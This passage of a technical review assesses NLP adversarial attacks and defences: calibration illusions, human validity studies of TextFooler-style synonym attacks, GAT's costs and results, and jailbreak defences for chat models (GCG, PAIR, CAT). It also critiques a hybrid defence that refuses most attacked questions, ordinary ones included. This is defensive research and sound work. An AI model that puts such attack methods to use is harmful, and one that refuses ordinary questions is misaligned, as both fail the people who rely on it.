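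They traced the overconfidence to gradient normalization, which divides the gradient of the weights by its own length at every update. This is separate from the normalization in PGD, which sets the length of a perturbation. Many developers use gradient clipping, which shortens a gradient only when its length exceeds a threshold. With clipping, the average probability was 97.16%. A likely reason is that a batch the model already classifies confidently has a tiny gradient, but normalization gives it as much influence as a batch the model gets wrong, so training keeps raising the confidence.

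To test for the illusion, Raina and colleagues recalibrated each model before attacking it:

1. Collect the model's logits on labelled, unaltered validation texts.
2. Find the temperature that gives the lowest average loss on these texts.
3. Attack a copy of the model that divides its logits by this temperature.
4. Run the original model on the texts that the attack produces.

The table shows accuracy under TextFooler on Rotten Tomatoes.

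| Training | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Ordinary, confidence raised at test time | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| Ordinary, normalized gradients | 47.2% | 18.8% |
| DDi-AT | 56.5% | 18.4% |
| PGD | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| PGD, normalized gradients | 58.0% | 17.7% |
| ASCC | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| ASCC, normalized gradients | 54.3% | 15.1% |
| FreeLB | 19.5% | 19.5% |

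Recalibration removed nearly all the apparent gains. PGD and FreeLB without normalized gradients kept their scores, so miscalibration, at least, does not explain their small improvements over ordinary training. The comparison does not include FreeLB++ or GAT. Its version of FreeLB took five steps of 0.03 from a small random start, so it searched a much smaller region than FreeLB++ does.

The uncalibrated figures can even rank versions of the same method in the wrong order. Increasing DDi-AT from three search steps to seven lowered its apparent accuracy under PWWS from 61.1% to 40.1%, but raised its recalibrated accuracy from 23.1% to 31.2%. A developer who tuned the method on the uncalibrated figures would have chosen three steps, the weaker setting.

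Raina and colleagues recommend this recalibration as a minimum check in every robustness evaluation. It requires the logits, or probabilities with enough digits to recover them. It also works poorly on underconfident models, so for those a second method searches for the temperature at which an attack leaves the lowest accuracy on validation texts. This search reduced an underconfident model's accuracy under DeepWordBug from 32.2% to 22.0%, while ordinary recalibration left it at 31.5%. The search is much slower because it repeats the attack at each temperature.

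Testing a model on adversarial texts made against another model is a weaker check. DDi-AT scored 52.5% on texts that TextFooler had made against the ordinary model, which is close to its uncalibrated score. GAIRAT had the same kind of failure on images, and multiplying the logits by 10 exposed it.

Raising the temperature during training can also provide some real protection. A high training temperature makes the probabilities more even, so the model has to push its logits further apart to fit the labels. With T = 200 and normalized gradients, accuracy under TextFooler after recalibration rose from 18.8% to 26.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 88.6% to 87.6%. This did better than PGD and FreeLB in the table, without any search for perturbations.

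### Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

Accuracy under attack counts any changed prediction as a mistake, which is right only if the original label still fits the altered text. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example where it may not. TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" in a negative film review. The classifier switched its prediction to "positive", which counted as a successful attack. A model that ignored the change would have scored higher for robustness.

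Crowd workers judged 100 successful adversarial texts for each attack and dataset, with ten answers per text. They saw both the original and the altered text and rated, from 1 to 5, whether the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both below the researchers' standard of 4 ("agree").

The wording of the question affects the workers' scores. When asked only whether two texts are "similar", they tend to give high scores to texts that share most of their words, even when the meaning differs.

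Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler until its average rating reached about 4. They required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between sentences, and added a grammar checker. The attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp. Most of the effect came from the word limit, without which success on IMDB returned to 87.1%. (The 0.98 comes from a different sentence encoder, so it isn't comparable with TextDefender's 0.84.)

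The stricter attack probably underestimates the problem because strict thresholds also remove good substitutions. Hauser and colleagues found that workers accepted a fair number of substitutions with lower similarity scores.

### From single swaps to whole texts

Hauser and colleagues made the strongest claim against these attacks, that 96% to 99% of successful adversarial texts do not preserve meaning. They had workers rate 100 individual word swaps per attack on a scale from 1 to 7, showing each swap with a little surrounding text. The share rated above 5 ("somewhat agree" that the meaning is the same) was 24% for TextFooler, 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE.

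They counted a text as valid only if all its swaps were valid. If q is the share of valid swaps and p(i) is the share of texts with i swaps, the estimated share of valid texts is

Σ_i p(i) q^i.

With q = 0.24, a text with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid, and a text with three swaps has a 1.4% chance. The formula assumes that valid swaps are spread independently across texts. If they were concentrated in a quarter of the texts, about a quarter would be valid, however many swaps each contained. Hauser and colleagues argue that their estimate is already generous, because readers are less likely to accept several changes together than each one alone. The ratings for individual swaps are solid evidence of poor quality, but the 96% to 99% figure depends largely on the independence assumption.

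### Why the automatic checks miss so much

Hauser and colleagues also found that TextFooler's sentence check compares the text after each swap with the previous version instead of the original, so small changes can add up. The check's threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.878, or an angle of 28.6 degrees. Two changes of that size in the same direction would put the text 57.2 degrees from the original, a similarity of only 0.54. When they compared every version with the original at the same threshold, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AGNEWS and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. They ran the attacks with TextAttack, and Li and colleagues built TextDefender on it too, so the benchmark's similarity limit may be looser than it looks.

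Even a correct comparison has limited value if the encoder's similarity score barely changes when words are swapped. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, took news stories that TextFooler had attacked and replaced the same words with other kinds of words. Antonyms lowered the sentence similarity about as much as true synonyms did. With random common words, the similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or higher, while attacks often set their threshold around 0.85 or below.

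The candidate lists also include words with the wrong meaning. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 of the WordNet swaps that PWWS makes. Only 20.2% matched the sense of the word in its sentence, while 75.4% matched a different sense. For example, "urge" is a synonym of "recommend" in some sentences, but not in "I highly recommend it". Their test is strict, because a word can fit a sentence even if WordNet doesn't list it as a synonym, and they did not ask people to judge such cases.

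### Meaning and label are different tests

The largest human study gives a more favourable picture of TextFooler. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people on more than 3,000 texts, including originals and texts altered by nine attacks. Participants saw one text at a time and labelled it positive or negative. They chose the correct label for 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the adversarial texts.

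| Texts | Correct label from participants |
|---|---|
| Original | 88.8% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% |
| PWWS | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% |
| BAE | 55.4% |

TextFooler's result was not significantly lower than that of the originals. Dividing each figure by 88.8% suggests that about 3% of TextFooler's successes and 20% of BERT-Attack's no longer carry the original sentiment. Participants did little better than guessing on BAE's texts. Accuracy under attack therefore understates how well a classifier handles valid texts, and the gap is larger for BERT-Attack and BAE than for TextFooler.

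In the same survey, participants rated TextFooler's preservation of meaning at only 2.47 out of 4. This low rating is compatible with the results above, because a swap can change what a review says about a film and still leave it clearly positive. Participants also suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of all the adversarial texts, compared with 21.4% of the originals. Such suspicion matters for a phishing email, which has to convince its reader, but much less for a test of whether a classifier identifies sentiment correctly.

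TextFooler does worse where the label depends on exact meaning. In *AdvExpander* (2020), three workers judged whether the two questions in each sampled pair had the same meaning. Their accuracy on TextFooler's examples was 71.5%. One faulty swap replaced "mechanical" with "mechanised" in "mechanical engineer". Dyrmishi and colleagues studied only sentiment, in texts of up to 50 words, and sampled the texts evenly across different shares of changed words. Their percentages may therefore not hold for long reviews or for attacks with tighter limits.

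Small studies by the creators of an attack need particular caution. In Garg and Ramakrishnan's own test of BAE, annotators recognised the original sentiment slightly more often in its replacement-only examples than in TextFooler's, but in the larger survey TextFooler was 30 points ahead. *TF-Attack* (2024) reports that, in a check on 100 samples, ten crowd workers correctly judged 93% of original IMDB reviews and 87% of those altered by its own attack. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) notes that such rates vary widely between papers because there is no standard way to measure them.

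Language models could make these checks cheaper. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) compared two language-model judges with human labels on 529 pairs of original and edited reviews. Of the edits both judges accepted, 94% were correct according to the human labels, compared with 83% of all edits. But the judges also rejected half of the correct edits. These were deliberate edits to opinions about food or service, so the result may not carry over to adversarial texts. If it does, two judges could produce a fairly clean set of adversarial texts, but the measured attack success rate would be too low because they would also reject many valid attacks.

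### What a robustness claim should report

- Clean accuracy, and accuracy under several attacks with different sources of candidate words, including the lowest result for each defence.
- All the limits on the attacker, whether the similarity check uses the original text, and whether the defender knew the synonym list. A small search budget can make a weak model look strong, including a generative one.
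- The number of texts attacked and the spread over several training runs. Morris and colleagues trained five models on each training set and found large differences in robustness between random starts.
- Results from attacks on the complete system, with averaged scores if it combines several predictions.
- Accuracy under attack after temperature recalibration.
- The share of successful adversarial texts to which people give the original label, alongside the same figure for unaltered texts.

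## How well does geometry-aware adversarial training perform, and what does it save?

Zhu and colleagues tested GAT mainly as a defence for BERT on short SST-2 sentences and much longer IMDB reviews. They added friendly texts to the training set and perturbed all the texts with either one step of FGM or 10 or 30 steps of FreeLB++. The attacks were TextFooler, TextBugger and BAE. These followed the TextDefender benchmark's limits on synonyms and sentence similarity, and could change at most 15% of the words on SST-2 and 10% on IMDB.

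### Short sentences

The table gives clean accuracy on SST-2 and accuracy under each attack.

| Training | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4% | 32.8% | 38.5% | 39.8% |
| ADA | 92.2% | 46.7% | 42.0% | 41.2% |
| ASCC | 87.2% | 32.0% | 27.8% | 41.7% |
| DNE | 86.6% | 26.5% | 23.4% | 44.2% |
| FreeLB | 93.1% | 42.7% | 48.2% | 46.7% |
| FreeLB++, 10 steps | 93.3% | 41.9% | 46.1% | 44.2% |
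| FreeLB++, 30 steps | 93.4% | 45.6% | 47.4% | 42.9% |
| FreeLB++, 50 steps | 92.0% | 45.5% | 47.4% | 44.6% |
| GAT, 1 step | 92.8% | 45.8% | 49.0% | 45.5% |
| GAT, 10 steps | 93.2% | 49.5% | 52.4% | 48.3% |
| GAT, 30 steps | 92.7% | 52.5% | 53.8% | 46.1% |

Zhu and colleagues present one-step GAT as more robust than FreeLB++ with 50 steps. But they tested on only 872 sentences, so an accuracy near 46% has a standard error of √(0.46 × 0.54 / 872), or 1.7 points. Under TextFooler, one-step GAT leads 30-step FreeLB++ by 0.2 points, or about two sentences, and trails plain ADA by 0.9. Both gaps are smaller than the standard error, so I count them as ties. Matching a 30-step method would still be useful if one-step GAT needs much less computation.

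The true error may be larger, because the attacks may have covered only a sample of the 872 sentences. For one-step GAT, an accuracy under attack of 45.8% and an attack success rate of 49.8% imply a clean accuracy of 45.8 / 0.502 = 91.2% on the attacked texts, not 92.8%.

GAT with 10 steps has a more convincing lead, beating 30-step FreeLB++ by 3.9, 5.0 and 5.4 points under the three attacks with almost the same clean accuracy. GAT with 30 steps is better still under TextFooler and TextBugger but 2.2 points worse under BAE.

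Ordinary FreeLB scored higher than every version of FreeLB++ under TextBugger and BAE. One-step GAT scored 0.8 points higher than FreeLB under TextBugger and 1.2 points lower under BAE, so neither is measurably better on those two attacks.

### Long reviews

GAT's lead is larger on IMDB.

| Training | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.2% | 30.7% | 38.9% | 36.0% |
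| ADA | 91.4% | 34.6% | 40.5% | 37.0% |
| FreeLB | 91.3% | 34.6% | 42.9% | 37.6% |
| FreeLB++, 10 steps | 92.1% | 39.5% | 46.4% | 41.2% |
| FreeLB++, 30 steps | 92.3% | 49.8% | 56.0% | 48.3% |
| FreeLB++, 50 steps | 92.3% | 50.2% | 56.5% | 48.2% |
| GAT, 1 step | 91.8% | 58.3% | 60.4% | 54.6% |
| GAT, 10 steps | 92.0% | 50.7% | 54.7% | 50.7% |
| GAT, 30 steps | 92.4% | 59.0% | 62.2% | 54.4% |

One-step GAT beats 30-step FreeLB++ by 8.5, 4.4 and 6.3 points. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many reviews they attacked. If they attacked 1,000, as TextDefender did, each figure would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, and sampling alone would be very unlikely to produce a lead of 8.5 points.

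GAT with 10 steps does worse than GAT with one step, by 7.6, 5.7 and 3.9 points. This is odd, because if a short search is effective because it starts near the decision boundary, a somewhat longer search should not undo most of the benefit.

One possible reason is step length. Zhu and colleagues took their step lengths from earlier papers and don't list them. If FGM's single step is longer than ten FreeLB++ steps combined, FGM searches the larger region. That would fit the IMDB results but not those on SST-2, where 10 steps did better than one. Variation between training runs could also be the reason, since the paper gives only one figure per model and no spread.

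A more serious gap is that Zhu and colleagues never tested FGM without friendly texts on IMDB, so it is unclear how much of the 58.3% comes from the friendly texts. Yang and colleagues' one-step training reached 67.3% without them, though with 30 epochs instead of 10 and a different baseline. One-step training may therefore work well on long reviews even without friendly texts.

The two best versions, 30-step GAT and one-step GAT, had about the same accuracy under attack by TextFooler, but the attack needed an average of 1,629 queries per review against the 30-step version and 1,004 against the one-step version.

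### What the friendly texts add

Zhu and colleagues tested the parts separately on SST-2. They combined three choices of added text with three kinds of gradient training and attacked each model with TextBugger. The table gives accuracy under attack, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Added texts | No perturbation | FGM | FreeLB++, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% (92.4%) | 39.6% (92.5%) | 47.4% (93.4%) |
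| Adversarial (ADA) | 42.0% (92.2%) | 42.7% (91.3%) | 51.5% (90.9%) |
| Friendly (FADA) | 44.4% (92.7%) | 49.0% (92.8%) | 53.8% (92.7%) |

The FGM column is the best evidence for GAT. One gradient step adds 1.1 points when it starts from the original texts alone and 4.6 points when the training set includes friendly texts. We would expect this if a search that begins near the boundary needs fewer steps.

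But comparing the first and last rows overstates the effect of friendly texts. Adding a second version of each text roughly doubles the training set, so ten epochs include about twice as many weight updates. Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy under attack rises slowly with more epochs, so the extra updates probably help by themselves. The ADA row also has these extra updates, so it is the fairer comparison. Restoring the last swapped word adds 2.4, 6.3 and 2.3 points over ADA, and only the 6.3-point gain is clearly larger than the sampling error.

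Friendly texts also lower clean accuracy less than ADA does with 30-step FreeLB++, from 93.4% to 92.7% rather than to 90.9%. Zhu and colleagues say friendly texts improve clean accuracy, but the improvement in the other two columns is only 0.3 points, or about three sentences.

The experiment covers only TextBugger, but ADA did much better under TextFooler, where ADA without gradient training scored slightly higher than one-step GAT. Restoring the last word may therefore reduce protection against the attack that produced the training texts.

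### Which attack made the training texts?

Zhu and colleagues don't name the attack they used to generate the adversarial and friendly texts, but it was probably TextFooler or a close relative that uses the same word vectors. They remark that ADA works only against the attack that generated its texts, and on SST-2 ADA raised accuracy by 13.9 points under TextFooler, compared with 3.5 under TextBugger and 1.4 under BAE. The software archive they published with the paper may show which attack they used.

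If this guess is right, GAT trained on the synonyms that its main attacker used, an advantage that TextDefender deliberately denies defenders. Attacks that take their words from a different source are then a better test. Zhu and colleagues ran two attacks on SST-2 that search more thoroughly, the particle swarm attack and a fast version of the genetic attack. The original particle swarm attack takes its words from the HowNet dictionary, while the fast genetic attack normally uses counter-fitted vectors, as TextFooler does.

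| Training | Particle swarm | Genetic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9% | 39.2% |
| ADA | 31.4% | 43.2% |
| FreeLB++, 50 steps | 38.4% | 49.2% |
| GAT, 1 step | 29.9% | 46.7% |
| GAT, 10 steps | 34.5% | 51.0% |
| GAT, 30 steps | 39.7% | 53.7% |

Under the swarm attack, one-step GAT is 8.5 points behind 50-step FreeLB++, and 10-step GAT is 3.9 points behind. GAT with 30 steps leads by 1.3 points, which is within the sampling error. Under the genetic attack, the 30-step version leads by 4.5 points. Zhu and colleagues conclude that GAT consistently outperforms other defences against such search-based attacks, but only the 30-step version leads under both.

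A shared word list would explain why one-step GAT matches 50-step FreeLB++ under TextFooler and falls well behind under the swarm attack. But it can't explain why one-step GAT beat 30-step FreeLB++ under BAE on IMDB, since BAE, like the swarm attack, doesn't use that list.

Tuning a defence against TextFooler alone would also be unwise. When Zhu and colleagues lengthened the search steps, accuracy rose under TextFooler but fell under TextBugger and BAE.

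### Changing the model instead

Zhu and colleagues also used GAT to train two successors to BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, on SST-2.

| Model and training | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 93.0% | 38.8% | 41.4% | 40.3% |
| RoBERTa, GAT, 1 step | 91.4% | 47.6% | 49.8% | 42.7% |
| RoBERTa, GAT, 30 steps | 93.2% | 52.1% | 54.2% | 47.0% |
| DeBERTa, ordinary | 94.6% | 53.7% | 55.1% | 49.8% |
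| DeBERTa, GAT, 1 step | 94.5% | 54.6% | 57.7% | 48.9% |
| DeBERTa, GAT, 30 steps | 94.7% | 60.4% | 62.0% | 52.2% |

Undefended DeBERTa is at least as robust as BERT with 30-step GAT, which scored 52.5%, 53.8% and 46.1% under attack, and it is 1.9 points more accurate on clean text. A developer using BERT could have got the same protection by switching to DeBERTa. One-step GAT adds almost nothing to DeBERTa's robustness, changing its accuracy under attack by +0.9, +2.6 and −0.9 points. The 30-step version helps more, adding 6.7 points under TextFooler, but without a FreeLB++ baseline for DeBERTa, we can't know whether the friendly texts contributed.

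DeBERTa's natural advantage depends on the attacker's limits, or perhaps on the version of the model. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) attacked models on a smaller version of SST-2 using TextFooler's default settings, which don't cap the share of words changed. Undefended BERT scored 6.6%, RoBERTa 7.8% and a later version of DeBERTa 8.6%.

In other languages, too, the choice of pretrained model can matter more than adversarial training. *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad, 2026) tests five encoders that classify the sentiment of tweets, before and after adversarial training, against three attacks. The visual attack swaps letters for similar-looking ones, often differing by a single dot. The word attack replaces the words that contribute most to the prediction with words suggested by AraBERT, one of the five models.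 The third attack paraphrases the whole text. The table shows accuracy under attack before and after adversarial training.

| Model | Similar letters | Word swaps | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 0% → 21% | 81% → 87% | 14% → 52% |
| MARBERT | 86% → 90% | 60% → 84% | 14% → 62% |
| CaMeLBERT | 17% → 34% | 71% → 86% | 22% → 67% |
| mBERT | 48% → 57% | 48% → 71% | 28% → 61% |
| XLM-T | 73% → 79% | 50% → 78% | 11% → 48% |

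Undefended MARBERT resists attacks that swap in similar letters far better than AraBERT does after adversarial training. Alajmi and colleagues suggest that MARBERT benefits from pretraining on noisy tweets in many dialects and mixed scripts. But no model is best against every attack. AraBERT resists word swaps best, possibly because AraBERT generates the substitutes.

The training took 25% to 40% longer than ordinary training and lowered clean accuracy by one or two points. These drawbacks are small, but the gains are hard to compare with GAT's. Alajmi and colleagues don't say whether they ran new attacks on the trained models or reused the earlier altered texts, and reusing them would make the defence look stronger. The word-level attack's perturbation rate, which counts character edits, was also high, at 64% to 82% for four of the five models, so many of the altered tweets may have meant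 something else.

### An estimate of the cost

Zhu and colleagues list their graphics cards but give no training times. Their main claim is that GAT saves search steps, so the figures below estimate how much computation those steps take and how much GAT uses elsewhere.

One-step GAT needs about four forward-backward passes for a batch of original texts and the matching friendly ones, two for each set. 30-step FreeLB++ needs 30 passes, and 30-step GAT needs about 60 because it runs the search on both sets.

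GAT also has to train a base model and attack every training text. At TextFooler's query counts against ordinary BERT, about 73 per SST-2 sentence and 714 per IMDB review, the attack would run the model 4.9 million times on SST-2 and 17.9 million times on IMDB. These runs need no backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so each counts as a third of a forward-backward pass. In batches of 24, the IMDB attack is then equivalent to

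17,860,000 / 24 / 3 ≈ 248,000

forward-backward passes. The same sum for SST-2, with batches of 64, gives about 26,000. The base model adds roughly 10,000 on each dataset, assuming it also trains for ten epochs.

| Method | SST-2, training only | SST-2, first run | IMDB, training only | IMDB, first run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB++, 30 steps | 316,000 | 316,000 | 313,000 | 313,000 |
| GAT, 1 step | 42,000 | 78,000 | 42,000 | 300,000 |
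| GAT, 10 steps | 211,000 | 247,000 | 208,000 | 467,000 |
| GAT, 30 steps | 632,000 | 668,000 | 625,000 | 884,000 |

On SST-2, the first run of one-step GAT takes about a quarter as much computation as 30-step FreeLB++. On IMDB, the first run takes only 4% less computation, because generating the texts uses up nearly all of the saving. IMDB reviews are longer, so the attacker has more words to rank and replace.

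Later runs can reuse the friendly texts, so they take much less computation. Training five models on IMDB to choose the settings would take about 467,000 passes with one-step GAT, compared with 1,563,000 with FreeLB++. Someone who trains only one model on long texts saves almost no computation.

The results for 10-step GAT on SST-2 are the strongest evidence for the method as a whole. Even in its first run, it takes about a fifth less computation than 30-step FreeLB++, and it is more robust under all three main attacks. 30-step GAT scores highest in most tests but takes two to three times as much computation as FreeLB++, so its results don't show that the method is efficient.

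Pass counts only roughly predict training time. When Wang and Lin timed RoBERTa training on SST-2, five-step FreeLB took 2.6 times as long as ordinary training, although it needs five times as many passes. Five-step PGD needs six times as many passes and took 6.3 times as long. If 30-step FreeLB++ also took about half the time expected from its pass count, it would be faster than the first run of one-step GAT on IMDB.

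The attack may be slower than the estimate too, since TextFooler also runs a sentence encoder on its candidates. At the speed Yoo and Qi measured, attacking all 25,000 IMDB training reviews would take five days. Limiting the share of changed words or running several attacks in parallel would shorten this.

### Why the baselines disagree

Undefended BERT kept 30.7% accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB in the GAT paper but only 10.3% in TextDefender. Both papers state the same limits on synonyms, similarity and changed words. TextDefender also caps the number of queries. The GAT paper lists no such cap, which should, if anything, make its attack stronger.

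The next table compares the two papers' results on IMDB under TextFooler. Changes are in points relative to each paper's undefended BERT. For FreeLB++, the table uses the 10-step version from the GAT paper because Li and colleagues appear to have used 10 steps on this dataset.

| Training | TextDefender | Change | GAT paper | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.3% | – | 30.7% | – |
| ASCC | 19.4% | +9.1 | 22.2% | −8.5 |
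| DNE | 28.0% | +17.7 | 14.9% | −15.8 |
| FreeLB | 29.4% | +19.1 | 34.6% | +3.9 |
| FreeLB++, 10 steps | 45.3% | +35.0 | 39.5% | +8.8 |

DNE helps considerably in one paper and does as much as considerable harm in the other, even though Zhu and colleagues built their version on TextDefender's code. The benefit of FreeLB++ also shrinks to a quarter from one paper to the other. Because the baseline results differ so much, GAT's 58.3% can't be placed in the TextDefender ranking, where FreeLB++ leads with 45.3%.

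The cause of the gap is unclear. Zhu and colleagues cut the reviews to a length of 200. The average IMDB review has about that many words, but many are far longer. Cutting them could make the attack harder by leaving fewer useful words to change. It could also make the attack easier if the 10% limit applies to the full review, because the attacker could then make all the allowed changes in the part that the model reads. Differences between training runs could also account for some of the gap.

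On SST-2, the gap between papers is even wider in relative terms. Undefended BERT scored 32.8% in the GAT paper, 6.6% in Wang and Lin's benchmark, and 7.0% in *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhu and Rao, 2023). The GAT paper's tight limit on how many words an attack could change probably explains much of the difference from Wang and Lin's result.

Defences also help less when the attacker has more freedom. FreeLB raised BERT's accuracy by 9.9 points in the GAT paper but by only 2.0 points under Wang and Lin's default TextFooler. Wang and Lin limited FreeLB's perturbations to a length of 0.2, so FreeLB++ or GAT might do better. But GAT's results on SST-2 show robustness to two or three word swaps, and its performance against an attacker without that limit is unknown.

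### Later tests of encoder defences

Later work has left most of these questions open. Wang and Lin compared eight defences on BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and the larger encoder BGE-M3, but did not include GAT or FreeLB++. Training at a temperature of 10 scored highest. For BERT on SST-2, it raised accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 6.6% to 41.6%, while PGD, FreeLB and a third form of adversarial training on embeddings reached between 8.6% and 10.7%. Training at this temperature took only about 10% longer.

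Much of that gain may be the illusion that Raina and colleagues described. To give the correct label a probability of 95% at a temperature of 10, a two-label network needs a gap of 29 between its logits. At the normal temperature, that gap gives a probability that rounds to exactly 1. Wang and Lin don't describe recalibrating the models before attacking them. Doing so would be a useful check on GAT, because Raina and colleagues' high-temperature training gained only eight points with recalibration.

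Wang and Lin's own variant adjusts the temperature to the model's uncertainty:

T = 10 + 0.5 H(p),

where H(p) is the entropy of the predicted probabilities. With two labels, the entropy is at most 0.69, so the temperature stays between 10 and 10.35. This variant scored 43.3%, 1.6 points more than the fixed temperature. Such a small adjustment is unlikely to be the reason, and the standard error on 1,821 test sentences is about 1.2 points.

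To study the effects of adversarial training for too long, Zhu and Rao trained BERT on SST-2 for 100 epochs with three methods, including FreeLB, using ten search steps. The loss on perturbed training texts fell to almost zero within a few epochs, while the loss on perturbed test texts kept rising. They call this robust overfitting and attribute it to memorisation. When they attacked the training texts again with up to ten PGD steps, two of the models still classified nearly all of them correctly. Accuracy began to fall sharply with more steps, so the models had learned to resist little beyond perturbations of the size they trained on.

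This could affect GAT, because its friendly texts stay the same in every epoch and are easy to memorise. But Zhu and colleagues saw accuracy under word-substitution attacks rise slowly over ten epochs. The two findings are compatible because a model that becomes more confident in its mistakes has a higher test loss even if it makes no more of them, and because perturbed embeddings are a different test from word swaps.

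To reduce the overfitting, Zhu and Rao used flooding, which stops the training loss from staying below a chosen level b. It replaces the loss J with

|J − b| + b.

With a flooding level b of 0.1, a loss of 0.04 becomes 0.16, so training pushes the original loss back up towards 0.1. Flooding improved robustness for all three methods when combined with adversarial training, but did not reliably improve it alone. Accuracy under TextFooler was 7.0% without flooding and between 4.1% and 7.5% at three flooding levels. Wang and Lin's results also contradict an earlier paper's claim that flooding alone makes models robust. In their tests, flooding raised BERT's accuracy on SST-2 by five points but lowered RoBERTa's and DeBERTa's.

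### A hybrid defence that mostly refuses

Abouzaid and colleagues used geometry in a different way in their 2026 hybrid defence. Its geometric part finds the direction v₁ in which a text's token vectors are largest overall and removes it:

X ← X − (X v₁) v₁ᵀ.

If v₁ is (1, 0), a token vector of (3, 1) becomes (0, 1). The idea is that attackers exploit a few dominant directions, so the model should rely on the others. The technique comes from work on encoders, but Abouzaid and colleagues applied it to LLaMA3-8B, a generative model they fine-tuned for question answering and fact checking.

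They combined it with two detectors that reject suspicious inputs, one based on the entropy of the model's output and the other on the model's stated certainty. A small network selects which of the three parts to use for each input. The table shows accuracy under a mixture of word and character attacks.

| Dataset | No defence | FreeLB | Geometric part | Hybrid, answered inputs only | Hybrid, share refused |
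|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking (FEVER) | 24.5% | 67.3% | 76.3% | 89.4% | 81.1% |
| Multi-step questions (HotpotQA) | 51.0% | 43.8% | 76.3% | 79.9% | 90.0% |
| Common sense (CSQA) | 48.0% | 22.1% | 70.5% | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| Social situations (SIQA) | 40.6% | 65.0% | 75.5% | 94.1% | 96.8% |

The hybrid's accuracy counts only the inputs it answered. On SIQA, it answered 3.2% of the attacked questions and got 94.1% of those right, or about 3% of all attacked questions. The geometric part answered every question and got 75.5% right. Refusing a malicious prompt is reasonable, but someone who asks an ordinary question with a few reworded phrases needs an answer.

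The result for the geometric part alone is therefore more interesting, and it beats FreeLB on all four datasets. But the comparison is flawed, because the undefended model scored higher on HotpotQA under attack (51.0%) than on unaltered questions (44.0%). An attack designed only to cause mistakes should not raise accuracy, so the two figures probably come from different questions or scoring rules. FreeLB's results are also uneven. It more than doubled accuracy on FEVER but cut it by more than half on CSQA.

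## Does adversarial training on embeddings protect large generative models?

A generative model writes text instead of choosing from a fixed set of labels. Its attackers usually try to make a chat model answer a harmful request that it would normally refuse, which researchers call a jailbreak. They aren't limited to synonyms and can rewrite the request or add any text to it, so the defender has no list of allowed substitutes from which to build a box or a hull.

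Robustness is also harder to measure in generative models. Researchers can check a classifier's prediction against the correct label, but they have to judge whether an open-ended answer is harmful. Most use another language model to do this. They report the attack success rate, which here means the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Standard tests include GCG, which adds text to the request, and PAIR, which rewrites it.

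Slightly shifting a request's word vectors is very different from rewriting the request or adding a paragraph to it. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, asked whether training on such shifts still helps models resist attacks that change the text.

### Training against one harmful answer

Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), needs a harmful request x, a safe answer y and a harmful answer z. The safe answer is always "Sorry, I can't do that". A ten-step gradient search finds the perturbation δ that makes z most likely. Training then minimises

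−log p(y | x + δ) + log p(z | x + δ) − log p(v | u).

- The first term makes the safe answer more likely under the perturbation.
- The second makes the harmful answer less likely.
- The third uses an ordinary request u with a good answer v, and keeps the model useful.

Suppose that, given the perturbed request, the model assigns a probability of 0.2 to the safe answer and 0.1 to the harmful one. The first two terms add to 1.61 − 2.30 = −0.69. If training changes the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.001, the sum falls to 0.22 − 6.91 = −6.69. Most of the drop comes from the second term, which has no lower limit because training can always make the harmful answer less likely. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore added cut-offs that stop training from pushing either term too far.

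Unlike FreeLB's search, this one aims at a particular wrong answer instead of moving away from the right one. It also limits each token's shift separately, to between 5% and 10% of the average length of the model's token vectors, so a longer request allows a larger total perturbation. With a limit of ε per token, the total perturbation across 16 tokens can have a Euclidean norm of up to 4ε.

A second version, CAPO, needs no ordinary requests. It compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, whose probabilities are p₀:

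h = log [p(y | x + δ) / p₀(y | x)] − log [p(z | x + δ) / p₀(z | x)].

The quantity h measures how much more the model favours the safe answer than the original model did. The loss is (h − 1/(2β))², where β is a setting. If β is 0.25, the loss is lowest at h = 2, so moving further towards refusing everything does not reduce it.

### What the search costs

CAT needs ten forward and ten backward passes to find one adversarial example. R2D2, an earlier method that trains on text from GCG, needs 2,565 forward and five backward passes, about 128 times as many in total. On one graphics card, CAT took 3.2 seconds for a batch of 64 texts and R2D2 took 1,568 seconds for a batch of 256, about 120 times as long per text.

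Xhonneux and colleagues give a higher figure for training as a whole, 299 times less computation than R2D2. That figure matches CAPO's total. CAT's listed total is lower and would make the ratio about 700. But R2D2 also processed 22 times as many texts as CAPO, so computation per text better shows how much the continuous search saves.

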